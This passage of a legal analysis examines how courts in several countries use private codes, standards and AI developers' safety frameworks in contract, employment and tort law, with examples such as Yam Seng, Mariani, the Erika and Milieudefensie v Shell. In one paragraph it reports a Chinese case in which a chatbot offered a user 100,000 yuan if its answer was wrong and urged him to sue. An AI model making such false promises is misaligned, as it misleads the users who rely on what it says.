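English claimants have since tried repeatedly to bring their contracts within Leggatt's "relational" category. Butler (2026), in *Good Faith; Bad Law?*, puts the high point at *Bates v Post Office* in 2019, when the judge listed nine signs of a relational contract, such as a long term and heavy investment by one side. Later judges have been less enthusiastic. In August 2026 Mr Justice Pepperall rejected a claim by Svella, a contractor that had received less work than it expected on Virgin Media's fibre network. *Another blow to the "relational contract"* (2026), a case note from 4 Pump Court, the barristers' chambers that represented Virgin Media, reports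 that he mainly asked whether the contract had a gap that made an implied duty of good faith necessary, and used the nine signs only as a "sense check". *Mind the gap* (2026), from the firm Peters & Peters, also says he started with that question.

The law may still change. In August 2025 another judge found an implied duty of good faith in a driving-school franchise and held that the owner's overbearing behaviour had breached it. Butler, who represented the owner, wrote in January 2026 that the Court of Appeal had agreed to hear an appeal. Younesi (2026) argues in *Beyond Relational Contracts* that courts should imply the duty in all commercial contracts.

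An English customer currently cannot use a code to add a safety test to a contract that already contains a full list of tests, because there is no gap to fill. An argument based on honesty has a better chance. In *Yam Seng*, Leggatt gave the example of someone who passes on information they believe is true, discovers that it is false, and says nothing while the other party relies on it. A developer that told a customer its model had passed certain tests, and later found that the tests were faulty, could be in that position if it said nothing.

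In *Bhasin v Hrynew* (2014), Canada's Supreme Court described good faith as a "general organizing principle" of contract law and created a duty of "honest performance" that applies to every contract (quoted in Bell 2014). The general principle gives courts less to enforce than it might appear, because it is a standard that underlies more specific doctrines, not a free-standing rule (Stoddard 2015). But according to the law firm Osler, parties cannot exclude the duty of honesty, although in some circumstances they can set their own standards for meeting it. A developer that assures a Canadian customer it still runs a test it has abandoned therefore risks a contract claim, whatever the contract's terms.

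In the United States, New York's highest court had read a duty of good faith into every contract by 1918, in a passage that Leggatt quoted, and both the UCC and the *Restatement* repeat the rule. The duty protects only the bargain the parties made. If a contract lets a developer choose "appropriate" safety tests for each release, and the developer runs none because it wants to launch before a competitor, it has abused its discretion and deprived the customer of something the contract promised. If the contract never mentions tests, a customer who demands them is asking for a new term, which the duty does not supply.

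Industry codes matter mostly in the first situation, as evidence of how an honest developer would have used its discretion. The UCC's uniform definition of good faith supports this use because it includes reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing as well as honesty.

### Codes and consumer rights in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital content and services that businesses supply to consumers. It applies when consumers pay money and, in many cases, when they only provide personal data, so it can cover a free chatbot. It excludes healthcare, financial services and most free open-source software.

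Article 7 requires the product to match the contract. Article 8 adds requirements that apply even if the contract is silent, because a business could otherwise write a contract that required very little of it. The product must be fit for the purposes for which people normally use products of its type. In judging fitness, a court must consider any applicable law and technical standards or, if there are no such technical standards, the sector's codes of conduct. The consumer does not have to prove that the business accepted the standard or that the trade regularly follows it.

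Even so, the codes only help decide whether a product is fit for its normal purposes. A chatbot that drafts letters and answers questions well is fit for most consumers' purposes even if nobody has tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Standards on security or on protecting children bear much more directly on what a consumer is buying. A developer's own framework is not a code for the sector. Courts would also have to decide how far a management standard like ISO/IEC 42001 counts as a technical standard for the product.

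A developer's own framework is more likely to matter under the second part of Article 8. The product must have the qualities, including security, that are normal for its type and that a consumer can reasonably expect given public statements by the seller or businesses further up the supply chain. A small company that sells a study app built on a frontier model might therefore have to answer for what the developer publicly said about the model's security.

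The seller is not liable for the statement if it shows that it neither knew nor could reasonably have known of it, that the statement had been corrected before the sale in a way comparable to how it was made, or that the statement could not have influenced the purchase. A developer that announced a safety measure on its home page could hardly correct the announcement with a line in a revised technical document. But the last exception would probably defeat most claims based on the frameworks themselves, since few consumers read them before subscribing to a chatbot.

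Consumers face a lighter burden of proof than business customers. When a business supplies a service continuously, as chatbot companies do, and a fault appears during the contract, the business must prove that the service met the requirements. The consumer can usually have the fault fixed, pay less or end the contract. The directive leaves damages to national law, so a user who pays nothing may have little to gain from suing.

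### How far a developer can keep its framework out of the contract

A developer that does not want its framework to become a promise to customers has well-established ways to prevent this. An entire-agreement clause makes the signed document the whole contract, which would make an argument like the one about ITC's letters much harder. Under a warranty disclaimer, the customer takes the service "as is". The developer can also reserve the right to change the service, or state that it mentions its framework for information only. The exclusions that defeated the "partnering principles" between Fujitsu and IBM show how effective such drafting can be between businesses.

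American law gives business customers little protection from these clauses. The UCC requires some warranty disclaimers to be conspicuous, and courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, but they seldom do so for a company that could have negotiated or gone elsewhere. England's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 protects business customers somewhat more. A supplier that uses its own standard terms to exclude liability for breach generally has to show that the exclusion is reasonable. The Act is less useful where the terms never promised the test.

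Neither system lets a supplier use a contract to exclude liability for lying. Leggatt cited an English insurance case in which a clause excluded "liability of any nature" for information the insurers received. The House of Lords held that the clause did not cover deceit, because parties to a contract assume the other side will be honest.

Consumers in the EU have the strongest position. Under Article 8(5) of the directive, a business can depart from the standard requirements only if it specifically tells the consumer which characteristic falls short, and the consumer expressly and separately accepts this when making the contract. A general "as is" clause in the terms of service is not enough. Under unfair-terms law in the EU and Britain, a standard term also does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them.

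### A hospital and a skipped test

Suppose an English hospital buys an AI service that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The vendor promises to develop, test and maintain it "in accordance with good industry practice", which the contract does not define. In its published safety policy, the vendor says it tests every new version on past emergency cases before release. It skips this test for one release to meet a deadline. The new version misses one in twenty of the urgent patients the old version would have flagged, and the hospital has to pay extra staff to recheck everyone.

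The vendor promised to work in a certain way, so the missed patients alone do not prove a breach. The hospital has to show that good practice required the test. It would call experts who know how other vendors of medical software handle updates. The frontier developers' frameworks would help a little because they show that developers see a need to test before release, but they mainly concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. The vendor's own policy does not establish what the industry does either, but it makes it awkward for the vendor to argue that no sensible firm would run the test.

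If the experts report that half the industry retests only after major changes, the vendor will say there is no settled practice. The hospital can answer that the contract called for good practice, and that the more careful half may be the better guide when patients' lives are at stake. This argument might well succeed, but the hospital could not make it if the contract had defined good industry practice as compliance with the vendor's current policies and the vendor had dropped the test from them a month earlier.

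The hospital must also show that the test would have revealed the fault, which depends largely on the size of the test. Suppose the vendor normally used 200 past urgent cases, all of which the old version flagged. If the new version has a 95% chance of flagging each case, its chance of flagging all 200 is about 1 in 28,500. With only ten cases, the chance is about 60%, and the hospital would fail to prove that the test would probably have made a difference. It would then have to argue that good practice required a larger test.

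If the hospital succeeds, it can claim the cost of the extra staff and probably any compensation it paid injured patients, up to any liability limit in the contract. An implied duty of good faith would add little, because the contract already deals with testing. The position would change if the vendor had told the hospital that the new version passed its tests. The EU directive would not help a hospital even in France or Germany, because it is not a consumer.

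### Why outsiders usually fail

The patients whom the system missed are not parties to the hospital's contract. In England, an outsider can enforce a contract term if the contract says so or the term is meant to benefit them, but commercial contracts routinely exclude this right. American courts ask whether the parties intended the outsider to have a right to performance. It is not enough that the outsider would have benefited from performance.

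Factory workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua sued Wal-Mart over its supplier code. According to the 2009 appeal ruling, *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (on FindLaw), the retailer had included labour standards in its contracts with foreign suppliers since the 1990s. The standards covered pay, hours, forced labour and child labour, and provided that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as inspecting factories, to implement and monitor them. The workers alleged that the monitoring was a sham, that only 8% of the audits in 2004 were unannounced, and that inspectors were pressured to write favourable reports. The court had to assume that these allegations were true because Wal-Mart had asked it to dismiss the case before trial.

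The workers argued that Wal-Mart had promised its suppliers to monitor the factories for the workers' benefit. The sentence they relied on appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection", and the contract set out consequences for suppliers that broke the standards but none for Wal-Mart if it failed to monitor them. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect. The word "will" was enough to bind ITC in *Yam Seng*, where the distributor needed the launch dates to run its business, but the surrounding text in the Wal-Mart contracts made the same word look like a warning to suppliers.

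The workers also relied on the suppliers' promises to meet the standards. The court held that an outsider can enforce a promise only against the party that made it, and the suppliers had made these promises to Wal-Mart. It also rejected the workers' negligence claims because Wal-Mart had taken on no duty to protect them.

The same reasoning would apply to the usage policies that AI developers impose on their customers. Suppose a policy forbids customers to use a model for harassment, and the developer reserves the right to monitor them and close their accounts. If a customer harassed someone, the victim could not sue the developer for breach of contract, because the customer made the promise and the developer only kept a power to enforce it.

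## Public-policy clauses and professional ethics

The factory workers who sued Wal-Mart lost partly because the company had promised them nothing. Public-policy arguments do not require a promise. They can defeat an agreement that both sides wanted. In the United States, they also let some employees sue an employer that dismissed them for respecting public policy.

### Agreements against good morals

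Section 138 of the German Civil Code voids transactions that offend good morals. Article 90 of the Japanese Civil Code and Article 153 of China's Civil Code void acts against public order or good morals, and Article 153 also voids most acts that breach a mandatory statute. In France, Article 6 of the Civil Code forbids agreements that depart from laws on public order and good morals. Since a 2016 reform, Article 1162 has also barred contracts whose terms or purpose conflict with public order.

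German courts traditionally ask whether a contract offends the sense of decency of all fair and right-thinking people. A profession's view of its own duties can be evidence of what that standard requires. For decades, courts voided agreements that made a lawyer's fee depend on winning the case, because they thought a personal stake threatened the lawyer's independence. The legislature did not put this ban into a statute until 1994. The courts were protecting the justice system, and a breach of professional rules was not enough on its own to void a contract. Since the Constitutional Court's 1987 rulings on the bar's guidelines, it would be hard for a court to find a contract immoral based on such guidelines alone.

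In 1991, the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, held that breaking rules of professional ethics carries disciplinary penalties but does not by itself void a contract. Japanese courts seem to have rarely used a private ethics code as the standard under Article 90 of the Civil Code, the public-policy clause. In one of the best-known Article 90 rulings, the Supreme Court in 1981 struck down a private rule, Nissan's requirement that women retire at 55 and men at 60.

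In 2019, China's Supreme People's Court said that breaking a ministry's rule, which ranks below a statute, does not normally void a contract, but can if the rule protects public order, for example financial security. A 2023 interpretation adds that judges should consider the parties' motives, how strictly the government regulates the activity, how often the parties made such deals, and the social consequences. Neither text explicitly gives private codes a role, though a judge could consult one about the consequences. In 2019, before the Civil Code took effect, the Beijing Internet Court used the public-order principle to void a contract for faking visits to a website, and confiscated the proceeds.

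No court appears to have voided an AI-related contract on this ground. A Chinese court recently refused to enforce an AI "promise", but for another reason. Li (2026), in the newspaper report *AI宣称说错就赔10万元，有人当真索赔近万元，法院判决：承诺无效*, describes a chatbot that gave a user wrong information about a university campus, offered 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI application is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration, and that its offer did not count as the company's own. Since there was no agreement, the question of good morals did not arise.

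### The American balancing test

Under section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against enforcing it clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In favour of enforcement, the court considers what the parties justifiably expected, what they would forfeit, and any special public interest in the term. Against enforcement, it considers:

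- how strongly legislation or earlier judgments support the policy
- how likely it is that refusing enforcement would further the policy
- how serious and deliberate any misconduct was
- how directly the misconduct is connected with the term.

Private codes are not on the list. Lawyers' ethics rules do affect contracts, but they have public authority because state courts adopt their own versions of model rules drafted by the American Bar Association, a private body. In *Calvert v. Mayberry* (2019), Colorado's Supreme Court held that a business deal between a lawyer and a client is presumptively void if the lawyer ignored the safeguards in the state's version of the rules.

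Suppose a customer pays an AI developer to switch off its monitoring for weapons-related requests, although the developer's safety framework promises such monitoring. The developer changes its mind and the customer sues. The developer's best argument would rest on the criminal law on biological weapons. Its framework might help to show that both sides knew what the monitoring was for, and so that the misconduct was deliberate. If the parties had instead agreed on early access to a model before its safety tests were complete, and no statute required the tests, a court would probably enforce the agreement.

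Even when the argument succeeds, it only releases someone from a promise and does not give anyone a right to have a test carried out. Ethics codes have had more effect in employment cases.

### The doctor who refused to work on a drug

Most American employees work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for any reason or none unless a contract or statute prevents it. In the 1950s, state courts began to make an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. The Colorado Supreme Court derived this exception from the law on void contracts in *Martin Marietta Corp. v. Lorenz* (1992). The court reasoned that because courts do not enforce contracts that offend public policy, they should not enforce an employer's power to end a contract at will when it is used against public policy.

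Dr Grace Pierce directed research on therapeutic drugs at the pharmaceutical company Ortho. In 1975, she was the only doctor on a team developing a liquid form of loperamide, a diarrhoea drug, for infants, children and elderly people. The formula contained saccharin, whose safety was then in dispute. The team agreed that the formula was unsuitable for the United States, and a version with less saccharin might have been ready in about three months. The others still decided to go ahead, apparently on instructions from the marketing division. Dr Pierce objected that continuing would violate her Hippocratic oath. Ortho took her off the project, and she resigned and sued.

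In *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corp* (1980), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee can sue over a dismissal that is "contrary to a clear mandate of public policy". The court listed legislation, administrative rules and judicial decisions as sources of public policy, and added that a professional code of ethics may express it "in certain instances". A code that serves only the profession's interests would probably not qualify, and neither would the employee's personal morals.

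Dr Pierce lost, although the court assumed in her favour that the dispute had cost her the job. The oath's general promise to do no harm did not specifically prohibit research without human testing. Ortho also needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it could give the drug to any patient, so she could not have harmed anyone by continuing. She had called saccharin controversial rather than dangerous, and accepted that her supervisor was entitled to his opinion. The court feared "chaos" if a single doctor's conscience could decide whether a research project continued.

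Justice Pashman agreed with the new rule but thought that Dr Pierce should have had a trial. He pointed to the Declaration of Helsinki, the Nuremberg Code and the American Medical Association's research guidelines, which limit experiments on human subjects. The majority replied that she had not relied on any of them. Later claimants have good reason to cite a specific provision from the start.

German law gives more protection to individual conscience. In 1989, the Federal Labour Court considered the case of doctors who refused to work on an anti-nausea drug after learning that their employer saw a possible use for it in nuclear war. The court held that an employer must take a genuine conflict of conscience into account when assigning work, though it may dismiss the employee if it has no other work to offer. The doctors did not have to rely on a professional code to object. German employers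 also generally need a good reason to dismiss someone, except in very small firms and during the first six months of employment.

### The accountant who would not find benefits

Diana Mariani was a certified public accountant at the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Colorado. She objected to several of its accounting practices, including the recording of a $3.5 million computer on the wrong company's books. Her supervisor also wanted her to identify benefits of a merger with two other insurers, but she could not find any because she believed both were insolvent. The company dismissed her in 1991, citing a restructuring.

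She relied on Rule 7.3 of the state's accountancy board, which forbids accountants to knowingly misrepresent facts or to subordinate their judgment to others. In the Colorado Supreme Court's *Rocky Mount. Hosp. & Med. Serv. v. Mariani* (1996), the company objected that ethics codes are too variable and ill-defined to give employers fair notice. The court held that they can express public policy, but set four conditions:

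1. The provision must serve the interests of the public, not those of the profession.
2. It may not concern merely technical matters or administrative regulations.
3. It must clearly require people to act, or not to act, in a particular way.
4. The public interest in the provision must be weighed against the employer's need to make legitimate business decisions.

The court held that Rule 7.3 was a sufficient basis for the claim and ordered a new trial. It also held that an employee who objects to an order and then does not do what the employer wants has refused it, even without an outright "no".

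*Mariani* supports private codes less strongly than its wording suggests. A state board had issued Rule 7.3 under a statute, the rule bound every certified accountant in Colorado, and the board could discipline those who broke it. The court did not have to decide whether a private association's code would have been enough to establish public policy.

### The engineer who refuses to release a model

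Suppose a Colorado AI developer's framework states that it will not release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities until an outside team has tested the safeguards. A new model has such capabilities, and the outside team needs three more weeks to finish testing. A manager orders an engineer to release the model that evening. The engineer refuses in an email that quotes the framework, and the company dismisses her.

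Under *Martin Marietta*, she has to show that the company ordered an illegal act or interfered with a public duty or important job-related right, that the order conflicted with a statute or a clearly expressed public policy, that her refusal led to the dismissal, and that the company knew or should have known why she refused. Her email establishes that the company knew or should have known her reason, and it helps show that her refusal led to the dismissal. The parties would dispute whether the framework expresses public policy.

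The framework meets *Mariani*'s conditions fairly well. Its stated purpose is to protect the public from severe harm, although the developer may also have published it to reassure customers. The company will call the test a technical matter, but the question of who may approve a release, and when, is not merely technical. The instruction is far more definite than the Hippocratic oath, and the company can hardly complain of poor notice of a document it wrote. The engineer is also better placed than Dr Pierce in one respect. The FDA had to review Ortho's drug before any patient could take it, whereas this model would go straight to customers, and perhaps criminals.

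The engineer would have a weaker case if the framework required only "adequate" safeguards, as many commitments do. She and her managers would then disagree about whether the safeguards were adequate, and under *Pierce* that is a difference of professional opinion. An engineer who refuses because nobody has run a required test has a stronger case than one who refuses because she thinks the test was too easy.

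But the framework fails on a more basic point, because the developer wrote it and can change it. If the company could create public policy by publishing a document, it could also repeal that policy an hour before the release. An engineer at a competitor without a framework would have no claim if fired for refusing to release an equally dangerous model. A court would probably conclude that the company had broken only its own rule, and that *Pierce* and *Mariani* do not protect employees against that.

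One Colorado ruling might help the engineer. In a case described by the Colorado Court of Appeals (2022), a trial judge thought that dismissing someone for reporting compliance concerns under a hospital's own policies could support a public-policy claim. The ruling is weak authority because the judge was deciding whether the hospital, as a public body, was immune from tort claims, and the hospital, seeking that immunity, had itself argued that the claim rested on its policies.

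The engineer might do better with a contract claim. Courts in many states treat some promises in employee handbooks as binding, as New Jersey's Supreme Court did in *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985). If the developer promised staff that it would not punish anyone for raising a breach of the framework, she may be able to enforce the promise. Employers often prevent this with a prominent statement that the handbook is not a contract.

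Her case would also be much stronger if the manager had told her to record that the outside team had finished its tests. Lying about results is close to what Mariani refused to do. In *Martin Marietta*, the employee alleged that the company wanted him to mislead NASA, and a federal statute prohibits false statements to the government. *Pierce* quotes a similar example from the legal scholar Lawrence Blades, in which an engineer will lose his job unless he falsifies his data or approves a product that does not meet specifications.

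### The ACM and IEEE codes

The engineer could also cite the codes of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the main professional societies in computing and electrical engineering. The IEEE code requires members to hold public safety paramount and to promptly disclose factors that might endanger the public. The 2018 ACM code calls for extraordinary care in identifying the risks of machine-learning systems. Under that code, a system whose future risks cannot be reliably predicted needs frequent reassessment or should not be used. The societies' 1999 joint code for software engineers is more specific and allows them to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests.

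The employer did not write these codes and cannot waive them, which gives them an important advantage over the framework. They also serve the public more clearly than many professional codes. But their authority is open to doubt, because nobody needs to join either society to work as a software engineer, and the societies can do little to a member who breaks the rules except expel them. Few software engineers hold a state licence, and the national licensing exam for them ended in 2019 because so few people took it. A company could argue that software engineering has no "recognised" code of the kind *Pierce* described.

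The IEEE came closest to a court ruling in a California case in the 1970s. San Francisco's new rapid transit system, BART, dismissed three engineers in 1972 after they raised concerns about its automatic train control. The IEEE filed a brief arguing that every engineer's employment contract contains an implied duty to protect public safety, so dismissing an engineer for fulfilling that duty is a breach. The parties settled before the court ruled.

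New Jersey's Appellate Division has considered private codes in other professions. In *Kalman v. The Grand Union Company* (1982), a supermarket had dismissed a pharmacist who objected to closing the pharmacy on a holiday while the rest of the shop stayed open. The court allowed the claim, relying on state pharmacy law and on the profession's code, which urged pharmacists to expose illegal or unethical conduct. Three years later, the same court rejected the claim of a nurse who had refused on moral grounds to give dialysis to a dying patient. The nursing code respected such objections, but the court thought this provision benefited nurses, not the public. No court seems to have accepted a private code in this way without some support in legislation or regulation.

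The *Restatement of Employment Law*, the American Law Institute's summary of employment law, gives some support for going further. It protects employees who refuse to violate a well-established public policy, and the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins reports that its examples include a "professional or occupational code of conduct protective of the public interest". The word "occupational" would help an engineer without a licence. The joint software code, with the developer's framework as evidence of which tests were appropriate, might get her case to a jury in a state such as New Jersey or Colorado. A judge would still have to accept a private society's code as public policy, and many would not.

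### Should public policy come only from statutes?

Courts in several states would reject the codes at the outset as a source of public policy. *Preventing the Professional's Impossible Choice*, a law review article on South Carolina, notes that some courts accept only criminal law, while others also accept civil or administrative law. The judges in *Mariani* listed California, Kentucky and Wisconsin among the states that required public policy to have a basis in the constitution or legislation.

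California matters most because many leading AI developers are based there. In *Green v. Ralee Engineering* (1998), its Supreme Court slightly relaxed the rule that public policy must rest on a constitutional or statutory provision. An inspector had complained that his employer was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection, and the court accepted federal safety regulations as a source of public policy because they implemented a statute. A private code would not meet that test. If a statute requires developers to publish frameworks or protects whistleblowers, an engineer would do better to start with that statute.

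There are two main reasons to insist on statutes. The first is notice, since an employer can look up the statutes that apply to it but may not know every code its employees follow. The second is authority, since a professional body has no mandate to make law. This objection also troubled Germany's Constitutional Court.

In *Mariani*, the Colorado Supreme Court rejected the argument that a statutes-only rule would remove uncertainty, because judges would still have to decide which statutes express public policy. A nurse who refused to cut her staff's overtime had lost in Colorado in 1978 because the licensing statute she relied on was too general, whereas Rule 7.3 was clear enough to support Mariani's claim. The court also stressed that a professional who must choose between the job and an ethical obligation is in an "intolerable position". *Mariani* limits the exception to clear provisions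 that protect the public, which addresses much of the concern about notice.

The reply is less convincing on authority. The state had authorised the rule in Mariani's case, so the court could allow her claim without giving a private body any power to make policy. The Colorado Supreme Court returned to the question in June 2026 in *Moreno v. Circle K Stores, Inc*, a case about a 72-year-old shop assistant dismissed after a confrontation with an armed robber. It still listed professional ethics codes among the possible sources of public policy, but emphasised that the power to create such policy belongs to the legislature. By five votes to two, it recognised a right to self-defence at work, based on a statute and the state constitution. The dissenting judges warned that the majority had left the public-policy exception "unwieldy and unpredictable".

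*Kalman* suggests a reasonable compromise, in which a court can require the public policy itself to come from legislation or regulation, then use a private code to work out what the policy demands of a particular professional. This gives private codes a role without letting their drafters make law. The compromise would not help an engineer whose only complaint is that the company broke its own framework. She would need to name a law that the release itself put at risk, such as one on product safety or computer security. In a Colorado case about an employee who had tried to deal with a mould problem, the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeal court, held in 2014 that it was not enough that some health statute might well apply.

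## Duties of care in civil-law tort

An AI system can harm people who have never worked for its developer and have no contract with it. In civil-law countries, these people have to rely on the tort articles of the civil code, which are as open as the articles on good faith. Article 1240 of the French Civil Code requires anyone whose fault causes damage to another to repair it. Article 6:162 of the Dutch code covers infringing a right, breaching a statutory duty, and violating unwritten rules of proper social conduct. Section 823 of the German code is narrower and mainly protects life, health, freedom, property and similar rights, so someone who has only lost money often has no claim.

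As with good faith, judges use concretisation to work out what a careful person would have done. German courts start from the principle that anyone who creates or controls a source of danger must take reasonable precautions against it. The owner of an icy path, for example, must grit it. The principle does not settle how early in the morning or how thoroughly, and judges often look to private rules for such details.

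### The ski federation's rules of conduct

Hardly anyone disputes that courts may use private rules to judge skiing accidents. The International Ski Federation (FIS), a sports body with no lawmaking power, adopted its rules of conduct in 1967 and has revised them since. Skiers must keep to a speed that suits their ability and the conditions, and anyone coming from behind must choose a route that does not endanger the people ahead. If a skier hits someone from behind and injures them, a court in Munich, Innsbruck or Zurich will normally start with that rule when deciding whether the skier was negligent.

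Courts differ on the legal status of the International Ski Federation's rules of conduct. Austria's Supreme Court holds that they are neither legislation nor customary law, but that they matter a great deal as a summary of the care skiers owe one another. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses them to measure the care that is usual in the sport, often in criminal cases about negligent injury. Some German appeal courts have treated them as customary law, which binds a judge. The difference rarely changes the outcome of a collision case. It could matter in a situation the federation did not foresee, because a judge who regards the rules as a summary can ask what care required there.

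Swiss judges apply similar reasoning to ski-slope operators. Guidelines from a Swiss commission on ski-run safety and from the cableway companies' association help define an operator's duties, but the Federal Supreme Court has held that local conditions may require more.

The FIS rules are unusually easy for a court to trust. The same skier is ahead on one run and behind on the next, so no group gains from a lax rule, and anyone on the slope can see whether others obey. An AI developer's safety framework has neither advantage, because the developer writes it, other people bear much of the risk if it is too loose, and outsiders mostly cannot watch the testing.

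### DIN standards

Manufacturers have a strong voice on the committees that write Germany's DIN standards, but users, researchers and public authorities can also take part, and DIN publishes its drafts for comment. In a 1988 case about a children's playground, the BGH held that DIN standards reflect the recognised rules of technology and are therefore especially suitable for determining what safety requires. They are still private recommendations, and a judge may depart from them.

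Breaking a standard can also help the claimant prove causation. If a firm ignored a protective standard and the accident was exactly the kind the standard is meant to prevent, German courts presume that the breach caused it. The firm then has to show a serious possibility of another cause.

Complying with a standard helps a firm less than breaching it hurts. In a 1994 case about a breathing monitor, the BGH held that a manufacturer cannot rely on compliance with a DIN standard if technology has advanced beyond it, or if use of the device has revealed dangers that the standard does not address. In a 2009 case about a car whose side airbags had inflated without a collision, it held that the manufacturer had to take the precautions that the latest science and technology made possible and that were reasonable in the circumstances, whatever the industry usually did. If no reasonable precaution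 would remove the danger, the court must weigh the risk against the product's benefits to decide whether the manufacturer should have sold it at all.

German manufacturers also carry part of the burden of proof. Since a 1968 case about a poultry vaccine, once a claimant shows that a defective product caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that it was not at fault.

German courts might well extend these rules to frontier models. If criminals prompted a model into helping them shut down a hospital's ventilators and a patient died, the developer could not defend itself merely by showing that every competitor's model could be made to do the same. It would have to show that it had used the best safeguards reasonably available, and the judge could still ask whether the model's benefits justified its release. Records of tests under a safety framework would help the developer prove that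 it had taken care, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would help show that it had organised its work properly. But breaching that standard would seldom trigger the presumption of causation, because the standard is not designed to prevent any particular kind of accident.

### The *Erika* and Total's inspection scheme

In the *Erika* case, French courts judged the oil group Total by a scheme it had chosen to operate. The tanker *Erika* broke in two in a storm off Brittany on 12 December 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil. Total had chartered the 24-year-old ship through a subsidiary. No law required charterers to inspect the tankers they hired, but Total, like other large oil companies, had a "vetting" scheme to check ships before accepting them.

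The criminal courts in Paris found that Total had vetted the *Erika* carelessly and convicted it of causing pollution through negligence. French criminal courts can also award damages, but an international treaty on oil pollution directs claims to the ship's owner and protects charterers such as Total unless they acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result. The appeal court held in 2010 that the treaty protected Total. On 25 September 2012, the Court of Cassation upheld the conviction but withdrew the protection, because it found that the failings the appeal judges had described amounted to recklessness. Total therefore shared liability for about €200 million with the ship's owner, its manager and the classification society that had certified the ship as seaworthy.

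A charterer that inspected nothing could also be at fault, because a French judge does not need a prior promise to find fault, and failing to vet can itself be careless once the major oil companies all vet their tankers. Total's scheme also gave it information about the ship and a chance to refuse it, which made it harder to claim ignorance. A charterer with no inspection rules could not have broken them, but it is easy to overstate how far the ruling penalizes Total for having tried.

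A frontier developer that tests a model, finds a dangerous capability and releases the model without the safeguards it had promised would be in much the same position as Total. A competitor that runs no tests might do better in court, but only while testing is rare enough for a judge to consider it optional.

### *Milieudefensie v Shell*

Milieudefensie, the Dutch branch of Friends of the Earth, sued Shell with several other groups. They asked the courts to derive a duty of care from human-rights documents and climate science, and to order Shell to cut its emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by the end of 2030. The claim covered the group's own emissions (scope 1), those from the energy it buys (scope 2), and those of others in its supply chain, mainly customers who burn its oil and gas (scope 3). The claimants estimated that scope 3 makes up about 95% of the total. Dutch law let them sue on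 behalf of the country's residents, so they did not need to find a victim whose loss they could trace to Shell.

The District Court of The Hague ruled for the claimants on 26 May 2021. They could not invoke human rights directly against a company, because human rights bind states. *The Power of Open Norms* (Kampourakis 2021) explains that the ruling rested on the standard of care in Dutch tort law, which the court interpreted by taking into account the rights to life and to private and family life.

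To decide what this meant for a company, the court used the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, companies should avoid infringing human rights and deal with harm in which they are involved. The Principles are soft law, meaning that states or international bodies have endorsed them without making them binding. The court still considered them a suitable guide because they had universal support, and for that reason thought it irrelevant whether Shell had committed itself to them.

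The 45% figure came from reports on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Shell had to achieve the cut within its own group and make significant best efforts to achieve it for its suppliers and customers. The journal article *Business and human rights implications of climate change litigation* treats the judgment as evidence that domestic lawsuits can harden soft law on corporate conduct.

On 12 November 2024, the court of appeal, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2024), upheld Shell's duty but rejected the figure. It agreed that human rights and soft law help define the standard of care, and that Shell must make an appropriate contribution to limiting climate change even where no statute requires it. It also noted that Shell had endorsed the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, which the first court had considered unimportant.

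The 45% is a worldwide average across all sectors, and some companies have to cut more than others. The court gave the example of a customer that switches from another supplier's coal to Shell's gas, which raises Shell's scope 3 emissions but may lower the world's. The judges looked for a figure for oil and gas alone and found that the experts disagreed. Even on the claimants' calculations, the necessary cut by 2030 ranged from 28.5% to 51.7% for oil and from 30.1% to 50.5% for gas. The International Energy Agency's figures were about 35% for oil and 18% for gas in 2021, and 28% and 23% two years later. The court declined to turn a changing forecast, which nobody had written as a legal rule, into a binding target for one company.

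The court also doubted that ordering Shell to cut its scope 3 emissions would reduce total emissions. About two-thirds of Shell's reported scope 3 emissions come from oil and gas that it buys from other producers and resells. Shell could have met the target by reselling less, and other traders would probably have supplied the same customers.

Private standards played a smaller part in the case than soft law from public bodies. The appeal court listed the International Organization for Standardization's Net Zero Guidelines among the documents under which companies are expected to act on climate change, and mentioned the guidelines again as a tool for influencing customers. Shell's own targets mattered more. The company argued that it had no influence over its customers' emissions, and the court replied that this argument was incompatible with Shell having set targets for those emissions.

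Shell's targets also helped it. It had publicly promised to halve its scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2016 levels by 2030, and had cut them by 31% by the end of 2023. The promise went further than the claimants' demand, so the court saw no threatened breach. Milieudefensie objected that Shell had weakened its targets before, but the court held that this alone did not show it would miss them.

A group seeking a similar order against an AI developer would probably meet the same difficulties. It could point to the Seoul commitments and the frameworks as signs that developers accept responsibility for severe risks. A Dutch judge might well derive from them a general duty to test models and limit those risks. But a judge could hardly impose one framework's thresholds on the whole industry after the appeal court declined to choose among the climate figures. Evidence that a developer had weakened its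 framework would not be enough to show an imminent breach either.

The Dutch Supreme Court heard Milieudefensie's appeal on 22 May 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026), Milieudefensie argues that an obligation without a target is not binding enough. The court considers no new evidence and reviews only whether the lower court applied the law correctly and explained its findings properly. It may also refer questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In July, Milieudefensie predicted in *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026) that an advisory opinion would come by the end of the year and a ruling in the first half of 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) allows for a ruling as late as the third quarter. No opinion appears to have been published by early December 2026.

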